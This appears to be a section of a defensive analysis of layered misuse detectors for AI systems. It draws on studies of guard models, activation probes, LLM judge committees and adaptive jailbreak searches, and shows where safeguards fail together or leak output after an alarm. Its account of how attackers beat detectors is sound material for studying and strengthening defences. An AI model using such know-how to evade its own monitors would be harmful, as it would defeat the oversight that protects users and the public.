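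Anthropic built all three detectors and trained the probe on the same kind of data as the classifiers, with labels from another of its classifiers. The probe differed mainly in reading the protected model's activations instead of the text. This is good evidence that detectors can be usefully diverse if they read different things, even when they share a developer and the same kind of training data. However, Cunningham and colleagues compared the detectors on recorded attacks, so their results don't show how much harder it would be for an adaptive attacker to beat the probe and the classifier together.

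Anthropic merged detectors that checked different parts of a conversation for the same family of threats. It didn't merge a weapons detector with one for leaked personal data, and Fable 5 still had separate classifiers for cyberattacks and biology. The merger therefore supports giving a detector the whole exchange, but it doesn't show whether one model should check for every threat.

### Committees of judges from different model families

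A company that can't install a probe might instead try several guard models from different developers. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HeteroGuard* with six small language models, each from a different family. Each of the 20 possible groups of three decided by majority vote whether answers from five other models were harmful. For comparison, they used three copies of a Llama model, whose verdicts could differ because each run was partly random. The figures for mixed groups are medians.

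| Model that wrote the answers | Harmful answers caught, mixed group | Harmful answers caught, three copies | False alarms, mixed group | False alarms, three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 43.6% | 49.6% | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4-32B | 41.4% | 51.4% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| phi-4 | 21.6% | 30.6% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.5% | 37.9% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2% | 36.6% | 12.9% | 4.8% |

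Chen and colleagues emphasise that the mixed groups' alarms were more often correct on the two GLM models. But in every row, whichever group caught more harmful answers also raised more false alarms. A company could get a similar change by adjusting a threshold, so these results don't clearly show a benefit from mixing. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of diversity from that of quality, since Llama may be a better or worse judge than the models in a typical mixed group. A fairer test would compare each mixed group with three copies of each of its members.

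A 2026 study from Singapore's public service also combined language-model judges and found that mixing models gave modest gains. This fits the evidence that strong language models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

Chen and colleagues' vote counts may be more useful than their majority verdicts. The share of answers that were really harmful rose with each additional vote, most sharply between one vote and two. They suggest logging answers with one vote, sending those with two for stronger review, and reserving the strictest response for unanimous votes. They call the method a way of sorting cases, not a complete guardrail, which is fair because the typical mixed group missed between a third and four fifths of the harmful answers.

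### Choices for the company with five detectors

The company doesn't have to choose between its five narrow detectors and one guard model. It can use the guard model where context matters, keep narrow detectors where they work well or cost almost nothing, and limit the damage if both fail. One possible arrangement is:

| Threat | Main detector | Different source of information | Fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
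| Jailbreak wording | Guard model reading the whole exchange | Probe, or the account's recent history | Cap on flagged attempts per account |
| Injected instructions | Dedicated injection classifier | Record of actions the assistant tries to take | No messages to outside addresses without the user's approval |
| Weapons requests | Guard model reading the whole exchange | Probe, or the account's recent history | None that would make a harmful answer safe |
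| Malicious code | Guard model reading the whole exchange | Results of running the code in isolation | Assistant cannot run code on live systems |
| Leaked personal data | Text patterns | Record of which files the assistant opened | Access only to the current user's records |

A company should add a detector that uses a different source of information before it adds another brand of guard model. If it runs the protected model itself, a probe is the obvious choice. If it rents a closed model, it can still use account history. An ambiguous chemistry question is weak evidence of an attack on its own, but much stronger evidence if the account's last nine requests triggered an alarm. A guard model that reads only the current conversation can't use that history.

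*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another check. After Claude answers, Anthropic's system adds a short instruction asking the model to assess the conversation for harm. The model has already processed the text, so this check also takes little computation. On Fable 5, it flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. Anthropic says self-assessment has also exposed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

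Self-assessment is much less independent than a probe combined with an external classifier, because the attacker has just manipulated the model that makes the assessment, and the same manipulation may affect the result. The 78 per cent figure measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't count misuse that both missed. Because the assessment comes after the answer, it is better suited to finding accounts to investigate than to preventing the first harmful reply.

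Unlike detectors, fixed limits don't depend on interpreting language. If the assistant's software lets it open only the current customer's records, no wording in an uploaded document can make it open anyone else's. An attack that bypassed every detector would then expose one customer's data instead of the whole database. Fixed limits do little against weapons requests, where the answer itself is harmful. For those requests, the company should put most of its effort into overlapping detectors. It should rely more on fixed limits for threats that require the assistant to act.

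The company also has to make sure that all its traffic reaches the detectors. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges over 11 months. No rule for combining detectors helps with traffic that never reaches them. A detector can also work correctly and still fail to stop an answer. In Sharma and colleagues' exercise, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to exploit a software fault that let through up to 128 tokens, or fragments of text, after the output classifier raised an alarm.

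### One patch for everyone, one flaw for everyone

A general detector is easier to repair than five narrow ones because engineers have only one model to update. In the earlier example, attackers had a working bypass for the guard model on 10 per cent of days. That would happen if a repair took 10 days and attackers then needed 90 days on average to find a new bypass. If concentrating on one model let the engineers cut repairs to two days, the figure would fall to 2 ÷ 92, or 2.2 per cent.

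The average number of open categories would then fall from 0.5 to 0.11, which strongly favours the general model if harm adds up across categories. But all five would still be open at once on 2.2 per cent of days, compared with 0.001 per cent for independent narrow detectors that took 10 days to repair.

Repairs can't start until someone notices the bypass. According to Poireault, when it brought back Fable 5, Anthropic opened a programme for researchers to report cyber jailbreaks. A smaller company can at least publish an address for reports and decide who will answer them at weekends. It can also lower the guard model's threshold while engineers retrain the model. Anthropic describes its own safety margin as adjustable in this way.

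Updates that block more and updates that block less need different precautions. Users complain within hours if a stricter update goes wrong, but a faulty looser one may let attacks through unnoticed. When Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier to allow more harmless questions, it consulted experts on a revised constitution and then checked that the new version still caught harmful requests. The company should release looser updates slowly, but it may reasonably rush out a stricter one to close a bypass that attackers are already using.

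Before an ordinary update, the company can run the new version on real traffic without letting it block anything. This trial has to be large if the false-alarm rate is low. At a rate of 0.05 per cent, 5,000 harmless requests would produce only two or three false alarms, too few to show whether the update had doubled the rate. With 50,000 harmless requests, the company would expect 25 false alarms at the old rate and 50 at the doubled rate, a difference it could easily detect. It can then release the update in stages, as the CrowdStrike outage suggests it should.

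The company should also delay retiring its old detectors. It can leave all five running for a few months, let only the injection classifier and the text patterns keep blocking, and review every case that an old detector flags and the guard model allows. Many will be false alarms. If the rest include attacks that only the old malicious-code classifier caught, the company has a reason to let that classifier block again.

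## How to measure joint failure in a working system

The company can learn which everyday attacks each detector misses by keeping its old detectors running beside the guard model. To learn whether they fail together against someone trying to get past them, it has to attack its own system and compare the results with the right baselines. Yang looked for earlier measurements of correlated failure inside a stack of language-model defences and found only one, an early version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment. Their revised experiment can serve as a test procedure.

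### Seven safeguards and two attackers

Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to get two freely available models to answer 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. The models were Vicuna, which complies easily, and Llama 2, which refuses much more readily. Each has about 7 billion parameters. One attack was an automated search that tries hundreds of candidate prompts for each request. The other used a language model to write prompts and revise them after reading the replies. The researchers adapted both attacks to each safeguard and ran them three times from different random starting points, which gave 300 attempts for each combination of safeguard and attack.

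| Safeguard | How it works |
|---|---|
| Guard model | An 8-billion-parameter language model judges the prompt and the answer |
| Text filter | Blocks prompts containing passages that the protected model finds improbable |
| Odd-text check | Blocks prompts with unusual surface features, without using a model |
| Middle probe | Reads activations from a middle layer of the protected model |
| Early probe | Reads activations from an early layer |
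| Safety prompt | Adds an instruction that encourages refusals |
| Vote | Answers several altered copies of the prompt and returns an answer of the commoner type, refusal or compliance |

Each of the seven is supposed to stop every kind of harmful request, so they overlap, unlike the company's five narrow detectors. The results below are for Vicuna under the automated search unless otherwise noted.

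### Attack the unprotected model more than once

The procedure starts with no safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked unprotected Vicuna three times, succeeded on about 74 per cent of requests, and compared which requests succeeded in each run. The correlations between runs were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, an average of 0.620. The runs agreed because some requests are easier to get answered than others, and the same search tends to succeed on the same ones. A detector could not have caused this agreement, because none was running.

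They then attacked each safeguard separately and compared the results in pairs. The 15 pairs that don't include the guard model had correlations between 0.488 and 0.646. The highest is only 0.026 above the baseline, and the three baseline estimates differ by 0.094, so the experiment gives no evidence that any two of these safeguards share a weakness beyond what the requests and the search produce by themselves. Without the baseline, the same correlations would suggest serious shared blind spots. The experiment also doesn't show that the safeguards are independent, since independent safeguards would have correlations near zero.

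Two runs aren't enough for a baseline. On Llama 2, the first two runs correlated at 0.504 and no pair of safeguards exceeded that, which seemed to confirm the Vicuna result. But a third run correlated with the first two at only 0.237 and 0.171, which made the baseline too uncertain to use.

Testers also need to give every run its own random seed, the number that determines a program's "random" choices. In an earlier version of the experiment, different safeguards shared seeds. If two safeguards have no effect on the search, a search with the same seed repeats the same attack against both, and their failures appear almost perfectly correlated.

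### Allow for some requests being easier than others

The next step estimates how much of a correlation comes from difficulty. Alotaibi and Ahmed scored each request by how often it had succeeded against bare Vicuna, then calculated the correlation that remains between two safeguards once this score is taken into account. The standard formula is:

partial correlation = (ρ_AB − ρ_AD ρ_BD) / √((1 − ρ_AD²)(1 − ρ_BD²))

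Here ρ_AB is the correlation between safeguards A and B, and ρ_AD and ρ_BD are their correlations with the difficulty score. If two safeguards correlate at 0.6 with each other and at 0.7 with the score, the partial correlation is 0.11 ÷ 0.51, or 0.22.

Across the 15 pairs, the average fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounted for 71 per cent of the association. With a different statistical model, the share was 83 per cent. But it was 34 per cent on Llama 2, and 48 per cent when the attacker model replaced the search. Yang applied a similar method to language-model judges of AI agents' actions and got shares from 32 to 62 per cent, depending on which other detectors were used to score difficulty and what counted as a miss.

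When two detectors miss the same request, the harm is the same whatever the cause, but the cause affects the remedy. In this test, a request's difficulty means how readily the protected model answers it, so the company might gain more from a protected model that refuses such requests than from replacing one detector with another brand.

Yang's results partly conflict with these. They show a clear difference between mechanisms: text-matching rules and a language-model judge were almost uncorrelated, while judges from different companies were correlated. Yang used a fixed set of actions, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed's search adapted to each safeguard and beat most of them on the same easy requests. Differences that appear on fixed inputs may disappear when an attacker targets each detector in turn. They can also shrink without an attacker, as they did on 558 risky pieces of code collected by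 another team. Every detector missed most of those cases, and Yang's rules and judges were about midway between independence and complete overlap.

### Give every detector the same inputs

Separate attacks on two safeguards can't show whether both miss the same prompt. To test that, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the 100 final prompts from each of eight searches, seven against the safeguards and one against Vicuna alone. They then ran all 800 prompts through every safeguard and through Vicuna alone.

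| Safeguard | Prompts blocked, out of 800 | Harmful answers | Correlation with no safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.5% | – |
| Text filter | 0 | 73.5% | 1.000 |
| Early probe | 0 | 73.5% | 1.000 |
| Odd-text check | 7 | 72.8% | 0.981 |
| Middle probe | 30 | 71.1% | 0.942 |
| Safety prompt | Changes answers instead | 71.3% | 0.645 |
| Vote | Changes answers instead | 57.0% | 0.440 |
| Guard model | 786 | 1.4% | 0.071 |

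The text filter and the early probe had a correlation of 1.000, the highest possible value for shared failure. Because neither did anything, this doesn't show a common blind spot in any useful sense. Four of the seven safeguards changed almost nothing, which testers can see only if they include a run with no detector. That run takes little effort but is easy to leave out.

The middle probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests when Alotaibi and Ahmed submitted them undisguised, but none of the 300 prompts that the search had prepared against it.

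A safeguard can also block many prompts while stopping few attacks that would have succeeded. On Llama 2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway, so the correlation between outcomes with the probe and outcomes with no safeguard was still 0.965. The odd-text check blocked only 295 prompts, but its correlation was 0.520 because it stopped many more that would have succeeded.

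Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found the same problem with a newer protected model, Google's Gemma 4. The test used 647 harmful requests, each worded in three ways, and seven detectors set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary prompts. In the wording that Gemma was most willing to answer, it answered 340 requests and refused 307. Every detector caught a larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones. Llama Guard 3 caught 26 per cent of the refused requests and 4 per cent of the answered ones. gpt-oss-safeguard came closest to equal rates, at 63 and 55 per cent.

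The company should calculate each detector's miss rate on attacks that its own assistant would answer. A detector can catch 90 per cent of the attacks in a benchmark and still add very little protection if the 10 per cent it misses are the ones the assistant would answer.

### Attack the assembled system

None of these measurements replaces an attack on the whole system. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked several combinations of detectors and compared the results with a prediction based on separate attacks on each member. In that prediction, a request gets through only if it had succeeded against every member.

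| Combination | Predicted from separate attacks | Best member alone | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 65% | 57% |
| Text filter and odd-text check | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 73% | 75% |
| Middle probe and safety prompt | 67% | 73% | 76% |
| Odd-text check and vote | 59% | 65% | 66% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. But the six safeguards together let through 57.3 per cent of attempts, compared with 64.7 per cent for the vote, the best single safeguard. The predicted rate was 47.3 per cent, so the improvement was less than half of what was expected.

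Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to safeguards affecting one another, but luck in the search could explain much of it. Each run against bare Vicuna succeeded on 74 per cent of requests, and the runs correlated at 0.620, so by the joint-miss formula any two of them would both succeed on only 67 per cent. The method would therefore predict that two safeguards with no effect cut successful attacks from 74 to 67 per cent. The first three pairs in the table fit this pattern almost exactly. Six members give more chances for one search to fail by bad luck, which lowers the prediction further. Whichever explanation is right, a company that combines results from separate attacks will think its system safer than it is.

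The full stack, including the guard model, let through 7 of 300 attempts. The guard model alone let through 9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On Llama 2, none of the 300 attempts got past all seven. The true rate could still be about 1 per cent, because an attack that works 1 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of failing 300 times in a row.

### Count false alarms on the assembly

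Alotaibi and Ahmed measured false alarms on 100 harmless prompts that the benchmark's makers had written as counterparts to the harmful ones. They counted a false alarm whenever a detector blocked a harmless prompt or Vicuna refused it. Vicuna alone refused 8. The count was 26 with the guard model and 39 with the safety prompt.

Tested one at a time, the seven safeguards refused 60 of the 100 prompts between them. Independent refusals would have brought the total to 81, so the overlap between safeguards seemed to reduce refusals. But the assembled stack refused 83 prompts, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. Some safeguards alter the prompt or the instructions that the model receives, and the combined changes caused these additional refusals. The stack also refused 398 of another 400 harmless prompts, which were chosen because models often refuse them by mistake.

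Adding six safeguards to the guard model therefore raised refusals of the benchmark's harmless prompts from 26 to 83 per cent and stopped perhaps two more attacks out of 300. These prompts resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. But thresholds don't carry over well from one kind of traffic to another, so the company needs to set its thresholds on its own users' requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set the middle probe to block about 1 per cent of a collection of general instructions, but at the same setting it blocked 26 per cent of the benchmark's harmless prompts.

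Karne compared single detectors and combinations under the same total allowance of false alarms, using 344 requests that Gemma refused in one wording and answered in another. At a 1 per cent allowance, the best single detector missed 153 requests. The best pair, which blocked a request if either detector flagged it, missed 163, and all seven detectors together missed 184.

Correlation was only part of the reason. Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed more requests together than independence would predict, but the excess was usually small. The best pair missed 153 requests and would still have missed 149 if its misses had been independent. Most of the benefit was lost because each detector needed a stricter threshold to stay within the shared allowance. Averaging the same two detectors' scores cut the number missed to 133, but averaging beat the best single detector for only one of the 21 pairs.

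### Change the attacker

The last step is to repeat the earlier ones with a different kind of attack. The attacker model tried a median of 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the automated search, so it should have succeeded less often.

| Safeguard | Automated search succeeded | Attacker model succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Text filter | 72% | 24% |
| Odd-text check | 74% | 24% |
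| Early probe | 75% | 21% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% |
| Vote | 65% | 19% |
| Safety prompt | 75% | 7% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

The attacker model succeeded less often than the search against everything except the guard model, where its success rate was six times the search's. Of the 64 attempts in which at least one attacker got past the guard model, the attacker model alone succeeded in 55 and the search alone in 6. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that about 81 per cent of the attacker model's attempts against the guard model still failed. But 78 per cent failed with no safeguard. The comparison is rough because each figure comes from a separate search, though it suggests that the guard model added little protection against this attacker.

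The safety prompt, by contrast, made no difference against the search but cut the attacker model's success rate by two thirds. A company that tested only with the search would have kept the guard model and dropped the safety prompt, while one that tested only with the attacker model might have done the opposite.

The general detector, a guard model, provided nearly all the protection against one attacker and hardly any against the other, which is the experiment's most important result for someone choosing between the two designs. It was the only one of the seven safeguards that did worse against the attacker that tried fewer prompts. If the company had relied on the guard model alone, a change of attacker would have removed most of the company's protection at once. The correlations between pairs of safeguards did not reveal this, because no pair stood out from the baseline under either attacker.

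### Which statistic to report

Correlation is only one way to describe how differently two detectors behave. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared ten. Suppose two detectors check 1,000 attacks. Both catch 917, both miss 17, and each misses another 33 that the other catches. Five of the ten measures give these values:

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
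|---|---|---|
| Correlation | (917 × 17 − 33 × 33) ÷ (50 × 950) | 0.31 |
| Q statistic | (917 × 17 − 33 × 33) ÷ (917 × 17 + 33 × 33) | 0.87 |
| Disagreement | Share of attacks that exactly one detector misses | 6.6% |
| Double fault | Share of attacks that both miss | 1.7% |
| Generalised diversity | 1 − (double fault ÷ average miss rate) | 0.66 |

A supplier could describe the same pair as weakly related (0.31) or strongly related (0.87) without saying anything false.

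Kuncheva and Whitaker also tested whether diversity predicts how well a team of classifiers performs. It did in simulations where all the classifiers were equally accurate and all the pairs equally related, but it did much worse on real medical data. Among 14,700 teams of three classifiers, no measure had a rank correlation above 0.47 with the team's improvement over its best member. One of their examples shows why. If two classifiers are always right and a third is always wrong, their majority vote is always right. If a second bad classifier replaces one of the good ones, the vote is always wrong, but one of the ten measures gives both teams the highest possible diversity score.

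In a related study on two data sets, Shipp and Kuncheva found that only double fault and a measure of difficulty tracked the accuracy of combined classifiers reasonably well. For overlapping detectors under an any-block rule, double fault on a set of attacks is the joint miss rate. The company should report this rate and each detector's own miss rate, and treat other measures as supporting detail.

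The difficulty measure is useful with more than two detectors. It is the variance, across inputs, of the share of detectors that get each input right, and is similar to the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's model. For seven classifiers that are each right 60 per cent of the time, Kuncheva and Whitaker calculate a variance of 0.034 if they are independent, 0.240 if they are identical and 0.004 if their mistakes fall on different inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards had a variance of 0.096, but it would have been 0.025 if they had failed independently.

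When the company is deciding whether to add a detector, it can also count the attacks that only the new one catches. Yang added rules to a text-matching detector and reduced its miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent. But the improved detector caught no additional attacks that any group of three language-model judges had missed.

### When the numbers can't answer the question

If a detector never fails in a test, its correlation with any other detector is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. If it fails only a few times, one request can change the correlation completely. The guard model let through three requests in each run of the automated search. Comparing it with six partners in each of three runs gave 18 correlations. In 11 of them, every request that got past the guard model also got past its partner, and the correlation was between 0.09 and 0.12, about the maximum possible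 with such different failure rates. In the other seven, the partner caught at least one of the three requests, and the correlation fell to about zero. The averages were low, between 0.014 and 0.110, even though the overlap was complete in most of the individual comparisons.

Detectors good enough to rely on are the hardest to test for correlated failure because they rarely fail. The company can use stronger attacks until the detectors fail often enough to study, or it can report an upper limit on the joint miss rate. If no attack in *n* independent attempts gets past both detectors, that rate is probably below 3/*n*, which is about 3 per cent for 100 attempts and 0.3 per cent for 1,000.

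Grading errors also add doubt, because someone has to decide whether each answer was harmful. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a language model for this. When they gave it the same answer twice, it changed its verdict 4.7 per cent of the time. It also declined to judge 240 of 8,003 answers, mostly ones from successful attacks. A second grader judged 167 of the 240 harmful. Counting all 240 as failed attacks would have lowered most of the success rates by 7 to 9 percentage points.

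One of the researchers then read 618 answers, most of which the grader was uncertain about or had declined to judge, and labeled 494 of them harmful, compared with 402 under the automated labels. The true success rates may therefore be somewhat higher than the published ones. Using the human labels lowered the baseline from 0.620 to 0.594, and still no pair differed clearly from it.

Adding more graders helps less than it might seem to. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

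effective number of judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

By this measure, nine language-model judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that a panel of ten was equivalent to 3.51 independent judges, and found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove the shared errors. A company will learn more from having a person check a sample of verdicts than from adding another model to the panel.

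Alotaibi and Ahmed's figures also come from small, old models, 100 requests, and single-message attacks. They didn't test prompt injection or long conversations. Karne's work with Gemma suggests that overlapping misses persist in newer models, but the requests were fixed in advance and no attacker adapted to the detectors. The company should use the same procedure but expect different numbers.

### Testing the five-detector service

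The company wants to compare three designs: the five narrow detectors, the guard model alone, and a combination of the two. Testers should test each with the same requests, attackers and amount of effort, and adjust thresholds so that each design blocks the same share of real users' harmless requests.

Evaluators can begin by attacking the assistant three times with its detectors switched off. Next they should run every detector on the same inputs, with blocking turned off, and record the results in one table with a row for each input, a column for each detector's verdict, and a column for whether the unprotected assistant gave a harmful answer. They can calculate nearly all the statistics in this section from that table.

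Joint failure is worth studying only between detectors that check for the same threat, such as the guard model and the old malicious-code classifier. A hundred attacks per threat are too few to show whether two detectors' misses are correlated. If each detector misses 5 per cent of attacks, testers can expect 0.25 joint misses in 100 attacks when the detectors are independent and 1.7 when the correlation is 0.3, which is too small a difference to detect. In 1,000 attacks they can expect about 2.5 and 17, which they can tell apart.

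Alotaibi and Ahmed's procedure measures failure across layers, so failure across threats needs a separate test. Suppose testers collect 40 bypasses of the guard model, eight for each of the five threats. They try each technique, unchanged, on 20 new requests for each of the other four threats, and count a threat as open to that technique if more than half of its requests succeed. They also submit the same requests without the technique, because some will get through anyway. Then they repeat the test with the five narrow detectors.

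Suppose that 6 of the 40 bypasses open all five categories and the average bypass opens 2.3. The earlier comparison assumed that every bypass of the guard model opens everything, which gave a 10 per cent chance of finding all five categories open on a given day. If attackers know one bypass, and it resembles those the testers found, that chance falls to 1.5 per cent and the average number of open categories falls from 0.5 to 0.23. With only 40 bypasses, the share that opens everything could plausibly be from 7 to 29 per cent. Attackers will also prefer the broadest techniques and share them, so the company should plan for those 6 rather than the average.

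Before testing, the company should decide how to count a request that a detector refers to a human reviewer. In Yang's study, one judge's miss rate was 1.4 per cent if referrals counted as catches and 9.8 per cent if they counted as misses, and the choice reversed five conclusions. Referrals should count as catches only if a person will review them in time.

Testers should also log which version of a rented model returned each verdict. Yang requested one model for 112 batches and received a different version for 50 of them. In 36 of those, the only sign of the change was a field recorded with each call. If the supplier changes the guard model in this way, the company has measured a detector it no longer runs and needs to repeat at least the same-input test and the attack on the assembled system.
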